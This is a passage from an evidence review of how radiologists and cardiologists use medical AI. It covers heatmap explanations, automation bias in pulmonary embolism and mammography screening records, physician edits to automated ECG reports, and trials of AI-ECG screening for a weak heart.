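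For each X-ray, the participants first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw four other X-rays with the AI's answers, two correct and two wrong. The researchers had selected these examples because a simplified model could learn from them the AI's answer for the original X-ray. The examples and the original all had heatmaps. On average, participants correctly predicted the AI's answer for six of eight X-rays, with individual results from five to seven.

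The AI was wrong on half of the eight X-rays. A participant who diagnosed every patient correctly and expected the AI to agree would have predicted only four of its answers correctly, no better than chance. A score of six out of eight suggests that participants could anticipate some of the AI's mistakes, which people reading X-rays with AI need to do in practice.

But the heatmaps nearly revealed the AI's answer. They showed the AI's estimate of the probability that each pixel belonged to a pneumothorax, and the AI based its answer on how many pixels had a high estimate, so a bright map usually meant a positive answer. Grad-CAM has no such direct link to the decision. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the heatmaps and examples improved the predictions. The design is still good, and larger versions could test the tools that hospitals actually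 use.

### Conflicting heatmaps for ECGs

On an ECG, a heatmap colours parts of the tracing. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* reviewed 121 studies of deep learning on ECGs and found that 59 used an explanation method, most often Grad-CAM. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 43% of the studies did not assess the quality of their explanations.

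*Unlocking the black box* (Krishna, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM and two other methods to a network that detects heart attacks in emergency patients. The three methods highlighted different regions of the same ECG, although they were explaining the same network. All the regions were clinically relevant, so a cardiologist who saw only one heatmap would probably have found it convincing.

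Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, measured this disagreement for 12 methods, using more than 870,000 ECGs from Utrecht. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then compared heatmaps by correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

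Heatmaps from different families of methods had little in common. Even within the group that includes Grad-CAM, correlations were below 0.10. When the researchers applied one method to the ten networks for the same diagnosis, the average correlation ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. A cardiologist could therefore see a different explanation after the manufacturer retrained a network, even if its accuracy stayed the same. Such a difference does not always mean that a heatmap is wrong, since two equally accurate networks may use different features.

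In another test, Arends and colleagues replaced what a network had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time. A faithful heatmap should then lose all resemblance to the original. Heatmaps from most methods did, but those from three methods kept some resemblance even after the whole network was random. One of the three was SmoothGrad, the most consistent method in the previous test, so part of its consistency may come from the shape of the ECG itself and not from anything the network learned.

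Grad-CAM did better here, and *X-Beat* (2026) reports a similar result for images of ECGs. The heatmaps from a trained network and a random one had almost no correlation (−0.038). A heatmap that passes this test depends on what the network learned, but it can still point to the wrong place.

For some diseases, researchers can compare heatmaps with medical guidelines. Doctors who suspect ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, look at the ST segment, a nearly flat stretch after the tall spike in each heartbeat. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 heatmap methods on networks for four heart conditions. For ischaemia, one method placed only 4.6% of its emphasis on the ST segment, although random emphasis would have placed 38% there. An adjusted version of that method placed 63.8% there for the same network.

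Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance for at least one condition. Several followed the height of the tracing, so they highlighted the spikes whether or not the spikes mattered for the diagnosis. Gumpfer and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. They also measured agreement with the guidelines, not with how the network works, so a low score could in principle mean that the network used something unusual. But explanations that scored 4.6% and 63.8% for the same network cannot both represent it accurately.

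This check isn't possible when an AI-ECG detects a disease that humans cannot see in the tracing, because no guideline specifies where to look. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* argues that explanations are particularly important for these uses. But cardiologists are also least able to tell a good heatmap from a bad one in these cases.

### Explanation or validation

Some people think explanations are necessary because doctors should be able to question an AI's results. A doctor who cannot tell whether an alert came from a sign of disease or from a badly attached electrode can only accept or reject it. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* suggests that many physicians will hesitate to act on such an alert. The ten nuclear medicine radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found explanations useful for confirming or challenging an AI.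 The FDA has also asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible.

The opposing view is that doctors need proof that a tool works but don't need to know how it works. Cardiologists rely on blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, though few could describe the test's chemistry. They need to know how results relate to heart attacks and that the laboratory checks its equipment. By this reasoning, an AI needs a known accuracy in similar patients, a suitable threshold and regular checks. *Reading between the lines*, a doctoral thesis (Arends, 2026), comes close to this position. It concludes that explanations should mainly help developers find bias and unintended behaviour, and should not count as proof that a model is valid.

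The experiments give little support to the claim that explanations are valuable because they create trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies in medical imaging, and four found that explanations were associated with greater trust. But greater trust is only useful if the advice is reliable, and the boxes in the 2022 experiment sped up agreement with both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

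The claim that explanations help doctors challenge an AI has better support, mainly from research in Milan. The pilot with 92 radiologists and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues count against it. Both had many more participants than the Milan research. They also compared separate groups, so the order of the sessions could not have influenced their results. On present evidence, a hospital should not rely on heatmaps to protect against wrong AI advice.

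Jabbour's experiment also supports Arends's proposal. A clinician who sees one heatmap highlighting the bones may dismiss it as an oddity, but a developer who looks through a hundred will notice the pattern. Testing the model separately on older and younger patients would reveal the same fault, and Jabbour recommends careful validation before hospitals use a model. Developers also have to choose their methods carefully, because the ECG results show that one method can hide what another reveals.

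The comparison with a blood test is limited, because laboratories regularly test samples with known values and can notice when a machine starts to give different results. The Swiss screening programme that Blum and colleagues studied did not know that its AI gave much lower scores to mammograms from one manufacturer's machines.

A troponin result also gives the doctor information she could not have seen for herself, whereas an AI's evidence from an X-ray often overlaps with the radiologist's. A heatmap could help the radiologist a little by showing that the AI responded to a different part of the image. If it shows the same part, she still does not know whether the AI detected the same feature she did. None of these experiments measured whether heatmaps stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice.

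Doctors can sometimes check an AI result without an explanation from the system, as when a cardiologist follows up an AI-ECG alert with an echocardiogram. A radiologist who doubts an AI mark on a mammogram may have to either dismiss it or send the patient for more imaging or a biopsy, so a reliable explanation would help the radiologist more than the cardiologist.

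## Records of routine use in radiology

In most of the experiments described so far, radiologists took part in a few reading sessions, on scans whose correct diagnosis the researchers knew. Hospital records cover years of work with real patients. They contain the software's output and the radiologist's signed conclusion, but rarely an independent diagnosis to show which was right.

### A clot alarm at eight sites

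Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis studied a large US academic health system that introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans for suspected clots, signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Nearly half of the scans were done before the tool was introduced. The agreement figures come from the 53,880 scans with AI results, which were read by 169 radiologists.

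Like other triage tools, this one moves scans with a suspected clot up the queue. It also displays an orange alert with a preview image and a heatmap for these scans, and a grey indicator for the others. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so in practice the tool gave a second opinion and did little to reorder the queue.

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The table shows approximate numbers of scans, calculated from the paper's percentages.

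| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 4,800 | 940 |
| AI did not flag a clot | 850 | 47,300 |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but the figures don't establish that, because the same gap in agreement rates would appear if radiologists ignored the AI completely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It would flag 90 patients with a clot and 18 without. A radiologist who is always right and never looks at the AI results would agree with 90 of the 108 flags (83%) and 882 of the 892 negative results (99%).

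Some of the disagreements may also be errors in data extraction. The researchers used language-processing software to extract the diagnosis from each written report. Radiologists and AI disagreed on only about 3% of scans, so even a small error rate in the software could account for a sizeable share of the disagreements.

The radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while one at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Chance explains part of this spread. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read about seven each, so most of them would have seen at most one flag.

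Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). Experience made no clear difference. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts. This would be expected if tired readers defer more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist rested the pointer on the preview image before signing. They divided the radiologists into four groups of 38 or 39.

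| Share of alerts the radiologist inspected | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 19.2% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the last group examined the alerts closely and found reasons to reject some. That is plausible, but frequent disagreement may also lead to frequent inspection, because a radiologist who sees no clot has a reason to look at the preview.

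The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.6 hours before the tool's introduction and 3.7 hours after. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a larger rise than chance would plausibly produce, although the paper describes both speed and mortality as roughly unchanged. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a higher share of emergency scans, so these figures can't establish whether the tool was harmful.

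### Learning or growing deference

Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Emergency patients alone showed the same drop, so the growing share of emergency scans does not explain it.

Suppose an AI raises 100 flags a year, and radiologists reject 30 in the first year and 12 in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, and the record would be the same in both cases.

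| | Real clots among the flags | False flags | Errors in the first year | Errors in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 88 | 12 | 18 real clots rejected | None |
| Growing deference | 70 | 30 | None | 18 false flags accepted |

In the first case, patients with a dangerous clot start getting treatment. In the second, healthy patients start getting blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. A hospital that counted only agreement would see the same improvement in both cases.

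Other changes could contribute. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention institutional pressure to follow the AI, because a missed clot could lead to a lawsuit. More sites joined over the years, and the vendor changed how the tool displayed its alerts.

The overall rate of clot diagnoses is weak evidence. If the patients and the quality of the flags had stayed the same, the fall in rejections would have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the tool was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could have hidden a rise of two percentage points during the first years.

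Learning also requires feedback, and radiologists get little of it here. The CT scan is the standard test for a clot, so when a radiologist accepts a flag, the patient normally starts treatment and no later test shows whether the clot was real. A radiologist can still learn by looking again at the marked vessel and recognising a small clot she had overlooked. But she is unlikely to find out that a flag she accepted was false.

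Some patients did have another scan within 30 days (1,375 in the paper's text, but 4,095 in one caption). The percentages imply that radiologists and AI had disagreed about only 74 of these patients.

| First scan | Patients | Second scan: both report a clot | Second scan: neither reports a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist reports a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI reported a clot | 26 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
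| Only the radiologist reported a clot | 48 | 7 | 26 | 15 |

These results do not establish that the radiologists were right to reject 17 of the 26 flags and wrong to reject eight, because a new clot can form within a month and an old one can dissolve. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both reported a clot on the first scan, they both reported one on only 36% of the second scans. The patients who returned were also a small and probably unusual group, since doctors rarely repeat the scan when a patient recovers. In addition, the same software analysed both scans, so it could repeat a mistake.

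An independent reference diagnosis would answer the question much better. Several chest radiologists could provide one by rereading the disputed scans without seeing the AI output or the original report. A hospital could have all the rejected flags checked, since there are only about 940. The panel would also need a sample of the accepted flags from each year, because those include the errors radiologists made by deferring to the AI. Mixing in scans without flags would keep the panel from guessing what the AI had reported.

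The hospital could then calculate, for each year, the share of real clots that radiologists accepted and the share of false flags that they rejected. If radiologists had learned, the first rate would rise without a fall in the second, whereas if they had only become more deferential, the first would rise and the second would fall. Both changes could occur together, and the hospital could tell from the two rates how much of each had occurred.

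Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to compare deaths, bleeding and other outcomes between patients whose radiologists often reject flags and patients whose radiologists rarely do. Emergency patients get whichever radiologist is on duty, so the two groups should be similar. The comparison could show whether accepting more flags helps, but not which individual flags were right.

### Dismissed alarms in breast screening

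When a radiologist accepts an AI alarm in breast screening, a biopsy usually shows whether the alarm was right. It is harder to judge an alarm the radiologist dismisses, because the woman goes home without a biopsy and any cancer may not appear for years.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read each examination that the AI software Transpara scored 9 or lower, and two read each one it scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but had to finish their own reading before turning on the software's marks. The software labelled about 1% of examinations, those with the highest risk, as "extra high risk", and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women in this group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

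The radiologists used that exception often. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with this label, so they dismissed the software's strongest warning for about 400 women. The radiologists seem to have chosen well. Among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 136 of the 189 they recalled from this category had cancer.

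PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, also recorded the radiologist's first decision. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI. The software, from the German company Vara, labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software marked the suspicious region and showed an alert, which the radiologist had to accept or reject.

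Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times, accepting it 1,077 times (48%) and rejecting it 1,156 times. After further discussion, the accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists had already called these examinations unsuspicious, so the researchers could attribute the change of mind to the alert. In the pulmonary embolism study, an accepted flag doesn't show that the radiologist changed their mind, because many of these flags concerned clots that the radiologist would have reported anyway.

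The rejection rates of 52% in Germany and about 16% in the United States don't mean that the German radiologists trusted AI less. The German figure leaves out alarms that the radiologist already agreed with. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than clots are among patients with suspected embolism, so we should expect a larger share of the German alarms to be false.

The German radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations labelled "normal" to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every two or three recalls after an accepted safety-net alert. An individual radiologist could hardly detect this difference from her own cases, but a screening programme can calculate it and report it to her.

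Both studies deliberately used the AI to influence radiologists. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make them more cautious about high-risk examinations and less inclined to recall women with low scores. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" label may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that label, 30 seconds on those with no label and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. The longer time on safety-net cases suggests that they didn't simply dismiss the alerts.

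MASAI also gives some evidence on learning. AI-supported reading detected 20% more cancers than ordinary reading in an early analysis of about 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the software and perhaps trusted it more after seeing the diagnoses of the women they recalled. If they had only become more deferential, false alarms should have increased, but the final counts were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. This favours learning over deference alone, although chance could explain the difference between 20% and 29%.

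Radiologists soon learn whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but they may never find out about a woman whose AI alarm they dismissed.

### Cancers after a dismissed alarm

Eisemann and colleagues did not know how many of the 1,156 women with rejected alerts had cancer. They planned to find out in a follow-up after two to three years, but no results appear to have been published yet. If the radiologists had accepted every alert, and the consensus conferences had recalled the same share as before, about 580 more women would have gone for further tests, increasing recalls in the AI group by 5%. Whether that increase would be worthwhile depends on how many of these women had cancer.

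The final MASAI results put an upper limit on how many dismissed extra-high alarms could have preceded an interval cancer, meaning a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. Even if all 82 had been among the roughly 400 women with dismissed extra-high alarms, only about one in five dismissals would have preceded an interval cancer. The true share is almost certainly much lower.

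In Norwegian data, Larsen and colleagues found that 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 with the version of Transpara that MASAI used. If the same was true in Sweden, about 37 of the 82 women with interval cancers had scored 10. The software gave 3,800 women a 10, and radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the whole AI group, so they must have cleared at least 2,690 women with a 10. As a rough estimate, at most about 1.4% of those cleared women would then have had an interval cancer. This leaves out cancers that radiologists found at the next screening, some of which may already have been visible.

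A cancer can follow a dismissed alarm without the radiologist having made a mistake, because the tumour may have been too faint to recognise or the software may have marked the wrong place. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* reviewed 120 interval cancers with an AI score of 10. The software had marked the right place in 93 of them. Of those 93, four breast radiologists judged only 25 visible enough that they might have been found at screening.

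*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a less favourable result for tomosynthesis, which produces a series of X-ray slices through the breast. Of 46 interval cancers, the software marked 16 in the right place and marked only wrong locations for 11. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on healthy tissue is right about that mark, even if the woman has a tumour elsewhere. If researchers checked only whether the examination had a high score, they would count this as a correct alarm that the radiologist ignored.

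Confirming that an alarm was false also takes a long time. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined high-scoring Norwegian mammograms that two radiologists had called negative. The researchers counted a woman as free of cancer only after two more negative screening rounds, which meant up to six years of follow-up.

An MRI scan can give an answer sooner. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, women with negative mammograms but a high AI risk score could have one. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who did were more than five times less likely to experience what the researchers call "early detection failure". The trial's software predicted risk rather than flagging visible lesions, but the same approach could work for dismissed alarms. A programme could offer MRI to a random sample of women whose alarms were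 dismissed and find out within weeks how many had cancer, though MRI can also raise false alarms.

### What records and experiments can each measure

Records can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. In PRAIM, some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their old program for the rest, because it had a better zoom function and using the same program as their colleagues made consensus conferences easier. A reading experiment would have missed this, since everyone would have used the program the researchers gave them. Because of the switching, examinations read without AI contained more cancers from the start, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

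Only records kept over a long period can show changes in radiologists' habits, such as the fall in rejected clot flags. Experiments usually end before such changes could happen. The PRAIM data come from the radiologists' early months with the software, so those radiologists may now reject fewer alerts.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, found that recalls fell by about 20% after a Danish programme introduced AI and rose by 13% after a Spanish one did. It attributes such differences to where programmes set the threshold and how they resolve disagreements, not to the algorithm. A dismissal rate from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another.

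Experiments have the great advantage that the correct diagnosis is already known. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the researchers could immediately count 13 cancers that the AI had flagged and second readers had dismissed. PRAIM's researchers need years of follow-up to count such cases. Experiments with planted errors can also show what a reader concludes about the same image with and without wrong advice, a comparison that records of routine use almost never contain.

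A randomised trial such as MASAI shows whether patients do better when radiologists use AI, but not which decisions the AI changed. Recording the radiologist's first decision, as PRAIM did, helps identify those changes when the AI raises an alarm afterwards, but not when she sees its label before she starts reading. To study the effect of such labels, a hospital could hide the AI output on a random sample of scans until the radiologist has reached a conclusion, then show it before she signs the report. An expert panel could check the scans on which she changed her mind. This would measure the AI's good and bad influence on decisions about real patients, and repeating it every year would show whether radiologists were learning or just agreeing with the AI more often.

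## Trials and records of routine use in cardiology

Cardiologists can check whether some AI-ECG alerts are right with an echocardiogram, which is quick and harmless, whereas radiologists rarely find out whether an alert they dismissed was right.

A cardiologist needs that second test when she can't check the AI's output by eye. If software prints "atrial fibrillation", a disorder in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, she can look for the small regular wave that precedes each beat in a normal rhythm. She can also check an echocardiogram's measurements. But she can't check an AI-ECG alert for a weak heart, hidden structural disease or a future rhythm disorder by reading the tracing. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the development of one such tool, EchoNext, has read more than 10,000 ECGs. "I can’t look at an ECG and see what an AI model is seeing," he told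 Physics World. Heatmaps don't solve this, because different methods highlight different parts of the same tracing.

### Corrections to the computer's ECG report

Hospitals have long records of how doctors correct the ECG machine's draft interpretation. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft with the signed report for 159,630 ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Doctors had edited 31.3% of the drafts. The drafts came from GE's Marquette 12SL, an older kind of program that follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning.

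Any difference in wording counted as an edit, whether the doctor had corrected a diagnosis or rephrased a sentence. The hospital recorded 769,088 resting ECGs between 2011 and 2023, but the researchers excluded those that no physician had reviewed and those read by physicians who altered nearly every report. Eight physicians had read far more ECGs than the rest, so the researchers drew 10,000 at random from each. Those eight still supplied half the sample, so their habits could have shifted the overall figure.

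The share of edited reports fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, though not steadily. Chiu and colleagues suggest that improvements in the software may explain the fall, and their counts for each version can be used to test this.

| Period | Reports edited | ECGs analysed by version 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 42.2% | under 1% |
| 2013–14 | 30.9% | 44% |
| 2015–16 | 47.6% | 88% |
| 2017–18 | 39.4% | 72% |
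| 2019–20 | 21.7% | 65% |
| 2021–22 | 25.6% | 49% |
| 2023 | 18.4% | 2% |

In 2015–16, doctors edited at least 41% of the reports from version 22, even assuming they edited every report from the other versions. In 2019–20, they edited at most 33% of its reports, even assuming they edited none of the others. Doctors therefore edited the same version's reports less often in the later period, so better software cannot be the whole explanation for the decline in editing. Different doctors may have been reading by then, or the same ones may have become less particular about wording or more inclined to accept the draft. We can't tell from the record which of these happened, as with the clot flags that radiologists gradually stopped rejecting.

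Physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%. Time of day made little difference. Based on the counts, physicians edited the reports for 32.0% of ECGs recorded outside normal hours and 30.4% of the others.

Doctors deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the program's drafts that contained it, and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. An infarct is an area of heart muscle that has died for lack of blood, so a report that wrongly included one could lead later doctors to think the patient had had a heart attack. The term doctors added most often, to 2,565 reports, was "prolonged QT interval", a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to dangerous rhythms. The program also missed many pacemakers. Only 446 drafts mentioned an electronic ventricular pacemaker, compared with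 2,036 signed reports.

Doctors may edit a correct draft or accept one that contains an error, so measuring errors requires readers who haven't seen the draft. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) measured errors this way for 526 patients with heart complaints in Wrocław, Poland. It is the source of the 39% error rate that Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite. Trained students read the ECGs, and two cardiologists who could not see the computer's version checked their readings. The program, from a different manufacturer, was wrong for 32% of patients under 60 and 46% of older ones.

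In Wrocław, the program missed signs of poor blood supply to the heart muscle in 43 ECGs and falsely reported them in 31. At Cedars-Sinai, doctors deleted terms for such signs 7,290 times and added them 869 times. If GE's program also misses these signs about as often as it falsely reports them, the doctors were much better at removing false statements than at adding missing ones. This is a guess, because the programs and patients differed, but it would fit the Nottingham mammography experiment, where missing marks did more harm than false ones.

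Clinicians don't always check a computer's reading, even when they can. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites an older study of ECGs on which the computer had wrongly printed "atrial fibrillation". Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, although the evidence against it was in the tracing. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood.

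An alert can save time when it is usually right and a doctor can confirm it at a glance. The ARISE trial in Taipei used AI to flag ECGs that showed a major heart attack, which cardiologists can normally recognise themselves. According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, 89.5% of the alerts were correct, and the time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes.

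### Measurements on the echocardiogram

The best-known trial of AI measurements also took place at Cedars-Sinai. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomly chose whether a sonographer or an AI would make the first estimate of the ejection fraction for each of 3,495 echocardiograms. A cardiologist who did not know the source then reviewed each estimate and could change it. Cardiologists changed 27.2% of the sonographers' estimates by more than five percentage points, compared with 16.8% of the AI's.

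Cardiologists could have made fewer corrections because the AI measured better or because its tracings looked convincing. Earlier readings of the same scans, made by other cardiologists in ordinary practice, help to distinguish these explanations. The final results differed from those readings by 6.3 points on average when the AI made the first measurement and by 7.2 points when a sonographer did. If the AI's tracings had only looked convincing, the final results should have been further from the earlier readings when the AI measured first. However, the researchers had excluded scans with poor images, and all the scans came from one hospital.

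The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* found few randomised trials of AI for echocardiograms. One recent trial tested whether cardiologists follow an AI that is correct about measurements they can see.

In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five US cardiologists each read 200 echocardiograms twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI's result and once without. Half of the echocardiograms showed severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The AI looks for patterns in measurements the sonographer has already made, such as the area of the valve opening and the speed of the blood, and does not analyse the images themselves.

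The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. It also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate ones, which showed signs of heart damage, and none of the 50 with mild or no narrowing. Yet the cardiologists improved only slightly.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases recognised | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| with a high pressure difference | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| with a low pressure difference | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Reading time | 6.0 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

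None of the gains in recognition was statistically significant. The time saved was.

Most of the errors concerned patients with a low pressure difference across the valve. A narrowed valve usually produces a high pressure difference, but a heart that pumps little blood cannot produce one, even when the opening is very small. The valve area then indicates severe disease while the pressure difference suggests something milder, and the AI's flag doesn't resolve that conflict. A cardiologist who has always trusted the pressure difference can keep doing so and believe that she has checked the AI against the evidence.

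Without AI, the cardiologists missed about 21 of every 100 severe cases. With it, they caught only four or five of those, though they would have caught them all by following every flag. This looks like automation neglect, but the AI's perfect score may overstate its accuracy because the developers built guideline criteria into the program, and the researchers used similar criteria, such as a valve area of 1 cm² or less, to decide which low-pressure cases were severe.

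Playford and colleagues also report a significant improvement in overall accuracy after excluding one cardiologist who did not benefit from the AI. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves little weight. Some of the researchers work for Echo IQ, which makes the software.

### Alerts for disease that nobody can see in the tracing

An AI-ECG alert for hidden disease justifies a confirming test, but not a diagnosis or treatment. To decide whether that test is worthwhile, a doctor needs to know its yield, which is the share of flagged patients given an echocardiogram who turn out to have the disease.

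Published accuracy figures don't give the yield, the share of flagged people who have the disease, because it also depends on prevalence. The figure "up to 81% of heart failure cases", from The Next Web's *An AI reads an ECG in two seconds*, is only the sensitivity. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes a model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If one in 500 people tested has the disease, then among 100,000 people the model flags 174 of the 200 who have it and 9,980 who don't. The yield is 1.7%, or one diagnosis for every 58 follow-up echocardiograms.

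EAGLE, the first large trial, tested an AI alert for low ejection fraction among 22,641 Mayo Clinic patients in the United States. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email suggesting an echocardiogram when a patient's result was positive, and more emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that clinicians who received the AI's results newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% in the usual-care group.

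Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a similar trial among 13,631 inpatients in Taipei who were not under a cardiologist's care. The AI analysed every patient's ECG, but doctors saw an on-screen alert only for flagged patients in the intervention group. The trial counted an ejection fraction of 50% or less as low, which includes hearts that are only mildly weak.

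| Flagged patients | Doctor saw the alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| Low ejection fraction found | 79 | 50 |
| Yield per echocardiogram | 34.2% | 20.2% |
| Found per flagged patient | 12.6% | 8.6% |

A doctor who orders an echocardiogram after this alert can therefore expect to find a low ejection fraction in about one in three patients. That probability is high enough to justify the test, but not to justify prescribing heart failure drugs before the result.

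The yield applies only to the flagged patients whom doctors chose to test, and nobody knows how many of the other 398 had a weak heart. The model's published accuracy can't be used to estimate that number, because it didn't hold in this hospital. With the stated specificity of 89.1%, the AI should have flagged at least 10.9% of patients even if none had the disease, but it flagged only 9.2% in the intervention group.

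It's also surprising that the alert improved the yield at all. The AI had flagged the patients in both columns, so doctors could not use the flag to choose which of them to test. The alert did not lead to more echocardiograms either. Doctors who received it may have examined patients more carefully before deciding whether to test, and they did consult cardiologists more often, for 29.3% of patients compared with 23.5% without the alert. Alternatively, whoever measured the ejection fraction may have known about the alert and traced borderline hearts as slightly weaker. This is less likely because the clearest increase was in patients with ejection fractions of 31% to 40%, well below the borderline.

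According to its developers' figures, the model misses more than a quarter of patients with a low ejection fraction, so a doctor who suspects heart failure should order an echocardiogram even if the model's result is "low risk".

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. AI-ECG raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (confidence interval 12% to 64%). Hospitals would have to screen about 204 people for each additional diagnosis, which is not many for a program that uses ECGs they already record. In the two larger trials, the number of echocardiograms hardly changed.

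Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The lower rating seems fairer because clinicians knew which patients had AI results. Also, every woman in the AI group of the Nigerian trial had an echocardiogram whatever her ECG showed, which would have uncovered more disease even if the AI were useless. The review also lists a yield of 19.5% for the Mayo trial next to the 34.2% from Taipei. Tsai and colleagues describe the Mayo figure as the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, so the comparable figure from Taipei is about 13%.

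None of this shows that patients live longer. Deaths within 30 days were almost equal in Taipei (4.3% with AI and 4.5% without), but a month is too short for heart failure treatment to make much difference.

### EchoNext and the cardiologists who read with it

EchoNext screens for a wider range of disease. The hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian, which developed the tool, reports in *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* that it ran EchoNext on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. The tool flagged about 9% of them. Roughly half of the flagged patients went on to have an echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of those tested had structural heart disease.

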